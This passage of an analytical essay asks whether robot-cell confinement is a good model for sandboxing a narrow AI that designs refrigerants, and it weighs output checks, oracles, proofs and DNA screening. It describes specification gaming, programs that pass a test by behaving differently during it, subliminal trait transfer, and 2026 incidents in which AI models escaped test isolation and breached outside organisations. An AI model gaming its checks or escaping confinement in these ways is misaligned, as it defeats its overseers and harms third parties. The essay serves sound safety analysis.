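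A stop device doesn't help with a defect like this. If every CFC factory had shut down on the day Molina and Rowland published their warning, CFCs from decades of use would still have been in the air. Likewise, switching off the system that designs refrigerants would keep it from designing another compound but wouldn't remove any already released.

Midgley and Henne lived among the people who would use their refrigerant and were trying to protect them from poisons and fires, so the CFC case can't show that ignorance of people causes delayed harm. Human chemists run the same risk, as a defender of sandboxes can fairly say, but that also means the sandbox does nothing to reduce it. Skipping tests that a human design would have to pass, because the AI is enclosed, increases the risk.

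### Trying to calculate a separation distance

Engineers use the formula S = (K × T) + DDS + Z to decide how far from a robot to place its gate. The table applies each term to the refrigerant file and, for comparison, to the earlier robot that takes half a second to stop.

| Term | Robot's gate | Refrigerant file |
|---|---|---|
| K, a person's speed of approach | 1,600 millimetres a second | No value: people don't walk towards the danger; copies and products travel to them |
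| T, the time until the danger is over | 0.5 seconds, from measurements | No value in advance: it depends on how many copies exist and how long the compound lasts |
| DDS, how far part of a body gets past the safeguard before it reacts | A distance that engineers work out from the gate | No value: nobody has to reach into the sandbox to get hurt |
| Z, an extra allowance for things like measurement error and worn brakes | A distance to suit the equipment | No value: there is no measurement to correct |

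S is the distance from the safeguard to the nearest point where the machine could hurt someone. It has no clear meaning for the file, because that point might be the chemists' own laboratory bench or a kitchen on another continent.

We can now estimate T for CFCs, though far too late to use it. If the safeguard reacted in 1987, when countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and the danger ends in 2065, T is 78 years, or about 2.5 billion seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, K × T is 3.9 million kilometres, but no two points on Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Moving away from a refrigerator also couldn't protect anyone from ozone loss, because the ozone layer covers the whole planet.

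At a robot cell, the formula covers the main hazard, the arm, even though ISO 13855 excludes fumes and other hazards that distance can't deal with. A design file's hazards are all of the excluded kind, so the formula doesn't help with any of them.

Chemists can partly restore the second cage condition by limiting how much of a compound they make. If a laboratory makes ten grams and all of it evaporates in a room of 50 cubic metres, the air will hold at most 200 milligrams per cubic metre on average. Chemists can calculate that before they start, even if they know little about the compound, and they can also work under an extractor hood. The calculation gets harder as production grows. The first samples of Freon could have harmed only the people and animals nearby, but by 1974 factories were making about 500,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, and everyone was exposed to the consequences. The ten-gram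 limit works because it applies to the compound, so it would work equally well if a person had designed the compound without a sandbox.

### Cars leave the robot cell too

A defender of the analogy can reasonably reply that a fenced robot's products also leave the cell and can also injure people far away and years later. If a welding robot makes a weak joint, the car may drive for eight years before the joint fails on a motorway in another country. Nobody concludes that the fence doesn't work, because its job is to protect people from the robot's own movement, and other people are responsible for the car. By the same standard, a sandbox should be judged by whether it stops the program's own actions, such as connecting to a chemical plant and opening a valve, and not by what a company does with the program's recipes.

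This reply corrects an unfairness in the comparison. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety supports it. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably and still pollute its surroundings, and preventing breakdowns and preventing pollution take different measures. The reply also still lets the analogy apply to programs that act directly, such as Brooker's customer-service agent.

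For the refrigerant system, though, the reply removes most of the analogy's value. The welding robot's movement is a serious danger whenever it runs, so a safeguard that deals only with movement is very useful. The refrigerant system itself only writes a file. The sandbox prevents it from doing anything else, but the compound in the kitchen is as dangerous as before. The original argument concluded that separation should make the system safe, but the defender can now conclude only that separation should make it safe apart from its results, which are the only reason the company built it.

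The two products also differ in who designed them. Engineers chose the shape of the car and the position of every weld before the robot started, so inspectors know what the finished car should look like. The refrigerant system chooses the compound itself, and the chemists use it because they don't already know which compound to choose. Its work is more like a design office's than a welding robot's. An engineering firm might lock its office to keep drawings from getting out, but the lock wouldn't show that a bridge built from those drawings was safe to drive across.

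Repeated mistakes are nothing new in manufacturing. A faulty robot program can spoil thousands of cars before anyone notices, and a bad car design can spoil millions. A file also has one advantage over a moving arm, which is that it leaves more time to prevent harm. There may be only half a second to stop an arm swinging towards a worker's chest, but a recipe can sit on a disk for months without hurting anyone, and a chemist has to decide to make the first few grams before the substance can reach a kitchen.

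## Can outputs be checked before anyone acts on them?

A recipe can't hurt anyone until somebody follows it, so the chemicals company has time to examine what its system produces. The fifth cage condition allows for this because it requires that what leaves the cell either be harmless or be checked by someone else. An output check is any test that a result must pass before anyone acts on it. Designs are harder to check than welds, because inspectors know what a good weld looks like, while the chemists asked for a compound they couldn't have named on their own.

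The company could restrict the system to a few answers people have already approved, ask an independent judge to review its work, require a mathematical proof that the work meets a specification, or screen the design when somebody tries to turn it into a physical substance.

### Sixteen answers or eight million bits

An oracle is a confined AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about one: it is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could send would lead people to release it, and release would bring it more reward than anything else. It would therefore always send that message, even from a perfect sandbox. They proposed two designs meant to be safe and useful under these assumptions.

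The first, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its developers consider safe. If the message that leads to its release isn't on the list, the oracle can't send it. In one example, the list contains companies, and the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the company it picks, |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is that company's rank at the end of the week. With 16 companies, the best pick scores 15/15, or 1. The fifth best scores 11/15, about 0.73, and the worst scores 0.

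If an oracle can only choose among 16 answers, its output carries four bits of information (2⁴ = 16), and people can study each answer before they switch the oracle on. A one-megabyte design file carries eight million bits. The number of possible files of that size has about 2.4 million digits, so nobody can approve them all in advance.

Developers might build a long answer from many short ones, such as two million choices among 16 options. That could defeat the limit on answer length, since answers that are harmless separately can form a harmful message together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's reward depend only on its next answer. A similar problem arises if developers trust messages of at most five bits and split a ten-bit answer between two oracles. If nobody can verify the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message,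 and both would gain if it led to their release. Developers have to verify and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

For the refrigerant, the chemists would have to write the list themselves. If they drew 16 compounds at random from the 1,000 that meet their four requirements, about three would be poisonous to breathe. Choosing one of the 16 takes only four bits, which is too few to hide a clever message in, but the system could still choose a poison. The chemists could realistically test all 16 compounds first, but then the system could never suggest one they hadn't thought of.

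### Predictions that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Usually the developers switch it off as soon as it has answered, give it no reward, and only then read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The reward is:

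R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of whatever the developers asked about, and o is the oracle's prediction. S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting its actual expected value for F. Under one such rule, −(F − o)², a prediction that is off by 3 scores −9 and a perfect one scores 0.

The oracle's score depends on its answer only when nobody reads that answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. As long as it can't tell beforehand which answers will go unread, it does best by answering every question accurately.

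Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. A network rewarded for accurate public predictions could instead predict 10.5 and be right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual network was not rewarded for doing this. It kept predicting the profit a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, so its error fell to zero when the prediction was hidden but not when it was public.

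*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that even an AI with no awareness of its own situation could make a self-fulfilling prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people want warnings to do the opposite and prevent what they predict. It proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users should no longer have to lose real answers.

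Reading a prediction doesn't change a compound's boiling point, so the refrigerant system's answers about boiling points are unlikely to be self-fulfilling. The design could still remove any incentive to mislead the chemists, but it needs a way to find out the truth after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The chemicals company would need an automated laboratory to make compounds from recipes that no chemist had read, which seems an odd safety measure. And if the laboratory measured only boiling point and pressure, a poisonous compound could still receive the highest score.

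### A judge the system knows nothing about

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine planners who use an AI system to design public transport for a new city. The planners first run it in a sandbox on data about an invented city, then on stranger data to see how it performs. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The planners must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

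Kumar and Garrabrant think that how well outputs can be checked depends partly on whether the system has a model of humans. The planners want a good network, but they can only check whether a design looks good to them. A system that can predict their judgement may find designs that impress them without being good. If the system knows only about transport, the planners' approval is better evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, where a mark is a better measure of what a student knows if she studied the subject than if she practised on past papers, because practice also improves her skill at exams.

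Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 100 good designs and 100 bad ones, and reviewers approve 90 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose another system produces the same mix but has learned what persuades reviewers, so they approve 90 good designs and 60 bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 60%, although the reviewers have worked just as carefully.

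Repeated debugging makes passing review weaker evidence that a design is sound, even when the system knows nothing about its reviewers. If reviewers reject a strange design, the developers will probably adjust the system and try again. They keep the first version that passes, which may have lost its flaw or may have one that the reviewers can't see. Suppose every new version is flawed, and reviewers have an independent 5% chance of missing the flaw each time. The chance that a flawed design passes within 20 attempts is then 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

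Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges, because it comes up less often. This seems right, since developers might try 20 versions of a system, while a single training run can involve millions of adjustments. The company could also keep a second group of reviewers who see only the final version and whose objections never lead to more debugging.

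An independent audit helps only with flaws the auditor can recognise. A toxicologist reviewing the refrigerant file might notice a group of atoms that often makes compounds poisonous. But no reviewer in 1930 could have known that Freon would damage the ozone layer, however honestly its designers presented it.

### Proofs and what they leave out

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on what impresses a reviewer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, who wrote the argument about side channels as davidad, and a group of colleagues proposed building AI systems around three parts:

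1. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A short, well-tested program can check a formal proof line by line, so people can use a proof written by an AI they don't trust. The program rejects any false step, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

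Suppose the chemists specify that the pressure in a refrigerator's pipes must stay below 20 times atmospheric pressure at any temperature from −30 to 60 °C. Their world model contains equations for the compound's pressure and the strength of the pipes. The system could correctly prove that its compound meets this requirement, and the compound could still be poisonous. The proof covers every situation that the world model describes, but the model doesn't include a pipe cracking in a kitchen or people breathing in the compound.

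Adding "and nobody gets hurt" to the specification isn't enough, because the verifier also needs a world model that predicts injuries from a compound's structure. Toxicologists can supply parts of that model. But a proof is only as reliable as the science in the model, so a verifier using the best knowledge available in 1930 would have approved Freon, which was later found to deplete the ozone layer.

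Another limit is that proofs can't find a requirement that nobody wrote, though they are very good at catching bad implementation. This matters if Leveson is right that software accidents come from unsafe requirements, not bad programming. Writing the specification formally may still force engineers to notice a few gaps.

Dividing the work between parts helps the case for domain-restricted systems. The system that designs the compound can work without a model of people while a separate checker holds the toxicology data. If the checker returns only "pass" or "fail", the designing system gets at most one bit of information from each result. The company avoids putting a catalogue of poisons in the designing system, but it still has to guard the checker.

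### Screening at the laboratory door

Biologists already have a check at the point where a computer design becomes a physical substance. Someone who designs a protein usually needs DNA or RNA that codes for it, and often orders it from a specialist company, many of which screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. This partly addresses the problem of copying, because even if a design file reaches a thousand laboratories, each laboratory's order still has to pass through a supplier.

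Ideally, screening would confirm that an order poses no biological risk. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that most tools approximate this by comparing the order with sequences already known to be of concern. They can rule out those sequences and close variants, but a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them may get through.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft-led test of this weakness, using AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The existing tools could not detect the variants reliably. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to a trade-press account, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). The researchers and the toolmakers then developed software updates, after which the tools flagged 72% on average, according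 to the same account. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average of 97% for the variants most likely to work. The two averages are compatible because many of the variants would probably not have worked as proteins at all.

This is a good result for a repair, but it leaves about 3% of the more worrying designs undetected. The danger of those designs is also uncertain. In heise's *Study*, a news report on the work, Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig objected that the researchers had predicted the hazards by computer without confirming them in a laboratory. She also said making such proteins on purpose still takes a lot of expertise.

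The check has gaps that better software can't close. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that screening is voluntary and that some companies sell benchtop machines that can turn a design into a protein without any outside supplier. A factory would have the same problem if some of its robot cells had no gate and nobody required one.

The chemicals company's closest equivalent to a DNA supplier's screening is a lab test of the first few grams a chemist makes. In one respect the company is better placed than the supplier, because it can test the actual substance instead of relying on a resemblance to known poisons. But the test covers only the effects that someone thought to measure, and a competitor with a copy of the file might not run it.

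### What no program can decide

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that a completely general check is impossible. They consider a checker called Harm that could take any program and any input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It works like this:

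1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. If Harm existed, people could apply it to the new program and find out whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single checker that is right about every possible program, but leaves open checking a particular program or a restricted class of them. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that engineers already use formal verification, proving that software has a desired property, for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think this can't help with a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, because such a machine would take in the state of the whole world and work on problems like epidemics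 and poverty. They may well be right, but the refrigerant system has a much smaller job.

A checker can also be useful without being right about every program, as long as it can reject the ones it can't assess. Suppose it runs each program for a million steps in a sandbox and rejects any that hasn't stopped by then. It will reject some harmless programs, but it will always reach a decision.

The company can also let its system finish and then examine the file, so it doesn't have to predict what the system will write. A simple program can check that the recipe uses only permitted ingredients and stays below a maximum temperature, and such checks always finish. Determining whether the compound is poisonous is then a matter of toxicology, and Turing's result doesn't affect how hard that is.

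The proof would matter more if the company asked for software, such as a program to run the chemical plant. An unrestricted program could contain the kind of trap described in the second step. The company could require a simple programming language in which every program must stop, though some useful programs can't be written in it.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A file can also contain information that no human reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported experiments on what they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the method and repeats part of the work. The researchers gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of pandas. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and removed any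 reply that contained anything else. They then trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student often became more likely to name pandas as its favourite animal, although the replies contained only numbers.

The replication confirmed the general finding, but the effect varied between models. It was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and for a few animals it was reversed. In an extreme case, Qwen mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for a control. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

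Researchers disagree about how much teacher and student models must have in common. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models built from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Dubiński's team also used models with a shared base and found that more complex traits, including new skills, partly passed between them.

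Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They trace it to LoRA, a common training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions used in training, but in 13% without them, which is close to the 9% for an untrained model.

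An October 2026 paper by Tang, Anand and Paulo, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradicts part of this. They found the effect in a small model even when they trained all of it. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but it was usually much weaker. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the two had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order.

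Scrambling the data may not reliably work. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared, and their smallest models still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. A specialised detector looks more promising. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a tool that could roughly reconstruct the teacher's hidden instruction from the data, even when the data had not changed a student.

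The students in these experiments were language models trained on the data, so the results don't suggest that a chemist could pick up a preference by reading a table of boiling points. The danger arises if the company trains the next version of its system on files the current one wrote, because a flaw could then pass between versions through files that every reviewer had approved. Removing suspicious passages wouldn't rule this out, so the company would do better to record which system wrote each file and avoid training related systems on that file.

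### Several checks on one compound

The company would probably accept full design files, since restricting the system to a list of 16 familiar compounds would defeat its purpose. It could then check the designs with a proof about pressure, a review by toxicologists and a laboratory test. The proof would not cover toxicity, so the company would have to rely on the review and the test for that.

Suppose the toxicologists catch 90% of poisonous compounds from the file alone, and the laboratory catches 95% of those that remain. Of the 1,000 compounds that meet the four requirements, 200 are poisonous. About 20 of these would pass the review, and one would pass both checks. If neither check rejects any safe compound, 801 are left, and the risk that the system's choice is poisonous falls from one in five to about one in 800.

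This calculation assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that 10 of the 200 compounds cause harm over 20 years and that both checks test only for rapid poisoning. All 10 would pass, along with about one of the others. The risk would then be about one in 74, and a third check for rapid poisoning would barely improve it. The company would gain more from a different kind of test, such as measuring how long the compound lasts in the air.

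None of these checks depends on the sandbox, but the sandbox helps by making the file the only thing that leaves. If the isolation works, the company knows that the system hasn't sent an unreviewed recipe to the production line, much as the managers of a car factory with a single exit know that every car has gone past the inspectors.

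## What changes when the confined system can act on its enclosure?

Inspectors at a car factory's only exit can check every car because the robots inside never create another exit. The robots meet the third cage condition because they don't search for weaknesses in their fences.

Many AI systems, though, are produced by an optimiser, a program that tries many options and keeps the ones that score best. If an option scores well because of a quirk in the enclosure, the optimiser keeps it too. This requires no intention and no knowledge of people or enclosures.

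Suppose one in every million possible programs triggers a fault in its sandbox, and the fault raises the program's score. A single program written for other reasons has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault. A search that tries 250,000 unrelated programs has a 22% chance of finding it, and a search that tries ten million is almost certain to. The search then copies the program that triggered the fault and discards competitors that didn't.

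### Circuits that used the room around them

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early demonstration, in which a search program designed a circuit on a real chip whose logic cells a computer could rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells, but no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than the delay of its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

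The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a way to wire the cells. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, fed the chip ten half-second tones and scored the string on the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two frequencies. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better strings. After about 4,100 rounds the output was clean. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks.

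Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing cells at a constant value and checking whether performance dropped. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely impaired the circuit. He suggested that these cells might be influencing their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

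The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the roughly ten-degree range the chip had been through during the search, but made brief errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) say that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson's results suggest.

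*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used a similar search to connect ten transistors so that they produced a steady signal at 25 kilohertz, without the capacitor that engineers normally use for timing. Random networks hardly ever produce such a signal, so he also rewarded strong output of any kind, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working circuit with a frequency within 1% of the target.

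Some other circuits scored well without doing the job. The scoring equipment sampled only two milliseconds of output, and when the researchers checked the output with an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. The circuits seem to have worked as crude radio receivers, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score.

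Other circuits depended on the laboratory's equipment. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. Others worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as an electrical path to zero volts. The oscilloscope is perhaps more worrying for anyone designing a sandbox, since an instrument meant to observe the circuit had become part of it.

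### Faults in simulated worlds

Bird and Layzell thought that anything like this was practically impossible in a simulation, because the programmer decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. This supports the case for sandboxes. If the refrigerant system runs as ordinary software on a processor that works as designed, it can't turn a circuit board into an aerial, and davidad's deterministic sandbox would make this kind of exploit even harder.

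But a simulation is also a program, and programs have bugs. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of searches that produced results their designers hadn't expected, many of them in software. In the video game NERO, players put walls around simulated robots to teach them to go around obstacles. The search found a way of wiggling that used a little-known bug to let the robots walk up the walls. The developers had to fix the bug before the robots would go around.

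Some searches got past limits on the machine itself. One group disabled the gripper of a robot arm and expected the arm only to push a small box around a table. The search found ways of striking the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly. A factory that relied on disabling the gripper for safety would have been less safe than it believed. Ordinary industrial robots don't raise this problem, because nobody rewards them for finding new movements.

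Rules about computing resources failed in a similar way. One project that used evolution to repair faulty software limited how much processor time a program could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever. In another experiment, programs earned points by matching correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks.

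Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to a safety test. He wanted to stop small self-copying programs from getting faster at copying. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. He then changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. The programs that survived only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population.

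Ofria's programs were far too simple to plan, but they passed a test by behaving differently during it. Babcock and colleagues wanted to test dangerous AI in containers, which are less useful for this if the system can respond to signs that it is inside one. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

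A case from physics is relevant to the refrigerant system. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found another arrangement that scored very well but broke a different physical law, and they then gave up on the collaboration. A chemicals company that scores compounds by simulation could get the same sort of result from a system that was given no text about people.

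These experiments can't show how often a search will exploit its surroundings. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection leaves out uneventful experiments. The barriers were also mostly weak. Nobody had built them to keep out an attacker, and any program could delete the answer files.

The faults were also fairly easy to reach through small random changes, and each one brought an immediate reward. A search like this would be unlikely to escape a sandbox that required 20 correct steps and gave no reward before the last. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of occurring at random, the full sequence would occur on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. A system would need some other way to find it, such as predicting the result of each step.

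### Accidental use and instrumental goals

A system uses its enclosure by accident when a search keeps a behaviour that happens to exploit it, without anything in the system representing the enclosure or what lies beyond. The evolved radio is an example. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A system whose goal is to answer a hard question might try to get onto the internet because it predicts that the answer is there. It then treats the sandbox as an obstacle, and can choose a step that is useless by itself because of what it makes possible later.

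A search produced Thompson's circuit, but the circuit did no searching itself. When Thompson loaded the best design onto a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. It recovered only because he restarted the search, which reached perfect performance within 100 rounds. By contrast, a system that makes plans can look for another way out during a single run, while its operators are still using it.

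Developers can remedy accidental use fairly well by stopping training, freezing the system, and testing it in the enclosure where it will work. If it doesn't exploit that enclosure during testing, it is unlikely to start later unless conditions change, much as a robot's program doesn't acquire new movements on its own. This would restore most of the third cage condition. Freezing helps less with a system that pursues instrumental goals, because the frozen system can still make new plans. Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room design is meant to address this by removing the motive to escape.

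It can be hard to tell these kinds of behaviour apart. Ofria's programs passed one test by stopping, and then got around the improved version. Their mutations were random, and his procedure kept removing programs that didn't pass, but someone who saw only the results might conclude that the programs were trying to deceive him. One way to investigate is to stop the training, repair the enclosure, and see whether the frozen system finds another way through. If it does, at least some of the searching is happening inside the system.

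*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* points out that even a successful STEM AI could create other models that consider things outside the subjects it was restricted to. The refrigerant system, for example, might find that training a small program is the quickest way to search a million compounds. Even if the developers had inspected the refrigerant system carefully, their inspection wouldn't cover that program.

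Hubinger describes this as a problem of "forwarding" a safety guarantee from one model to the models it finds. He thinks it arises in every scheme for ensuring that a model pursues the intended goal, and that it is especially serious for STEM AI. Layzell's experiment is a simple illustration of how it could happen. His search program represented only switch settings and scores, but some of the circuits it produced picked up radio waves. The developers could forbid the refrigerant system to write or train programs, but it would then lose a useful tool.

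### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 two AI developers reported that their models had reached outside systems during tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during cybersecurity evaluations in July its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during tests involving an outside partner's environment, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

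OpenAI's models got past an enclosure that was supposed to be closed, whereas people had left Anthropic's open. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes the Claude incidents to a misconfigured test in environments that should have been isolated. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but this rate doesn't measure how readily the models would use a gap, because nobody knows how often they found one or had a use for it.

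The Claude incidents resemble the robot deaths during maintenance that Layne counted, because in both settings a barrier that is sound in principle can fail when people open it or set it up badly. Better procedures, such as lockout at a robot cell, should therefore help.

An open gate at a robot cell hurts nobody until a person walks in, because the robot is bolted to the floor. In the Claude incidents, the model got out through a gap in its confinement and reached organisations that had no part in the test. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, two of the three had not detected the activity. A factory can train workers to stay outside the fence, but nobody can give a similar instruction to a company that doesn't know the test is taking place.

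None of the robot deaths that Sanderson and colleagues described really resembles OpenAI's case, because in all of them a person had entered the robot's working area. The closest comparison is a robot that bends its fence, but that robot wouldn't then try another panel.

People at OpenAI were partly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, says the behaviour began more than two months before the breach. It adds that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of security as of alignment, meaning that the models' aims didn't match their developers'. There were warnings at the Michigan factory too, where the dead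 man's co-workers had seen him inside the rails before.

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. If that is right, getting out was an instrumental goal rather than an accident, even without any malice towards Hugging Face. The evolved circuits could not take new facts into account during a run, but the Claude incidents suggest that a model can. IntelliNews reports that one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was a real system, while another stopped when it concluded the same.

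Much of this evidence comes from the developers, who know the most about what happened but also have reputations to protect. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved.

A bigger limitation for the robot argument is that these incidents involved a different kind of system from the refrigerant one. They involved general systems trained on huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about computers and how people break into them. The systems were also taking cybersecurity tests, where the goal is to find weaknesses, and OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. The incidents are therefore limited evidence of how the refrigerant system would behave.

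The incidents show that capable systems can get past an enclosure that competent engineers meant to keep closed. The evolved circuits show that a search can exploit its surroundings without any knowledge. But neither is direct evidence of what a very capable system trained only on chemistry would do, because the circuits were extremely simple and the agents had been trained on text about almost everything.

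### Two programs that play board games

Go is a good example for defenders of confinement. Programs that learned the game by playing against themselves have been far better than any human player for years, and there is no well-known case of one tampering with its computer. Greater skill doesn't seem to make tampering more likely. On each turn the program chooses one of at most 361 points on the board, or passes. A stronger program chooses better from the same list, but no move on the list affects the sandbox, so even an unlimited search would find no way to exploit it. The program also can't change the rules that decide who wins.

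This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks every powerful optimiser must eventually attack its enclosure, but it doesn't show that a narrow subject is enough to prevent an attack. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry had evolved a neural network that could choose squares very far away. When it did, the opposing programs tried to expand their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way.

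The tic-tac-toe network knew no more about people or computers than a Go program does. It could crash its opponents because it had a practically unlimited list of moves, and the opponents' software couldn't handle all of them. A fault in a Go program's rules might well produce equally odd games. Another search exploited an unknown bug in the Atari game Q*bert to raise the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, but this affected only the game.

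The refrigerant system could resemble either program, depending on what its developers let it do. If it can only enter a molecular structure and a recipe into a form for a separate program to score, it is fairly close to Go. It might still exploit errors in the scoring, as Punch's search did with carbon, but the chemists would probably notice when they tried to make the compound. If it can write and run its own programs and manage its own files, it can take many more actions, and nobody has checked how all of them affect the sandbox.

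## Is another kind of confinement a closer match?

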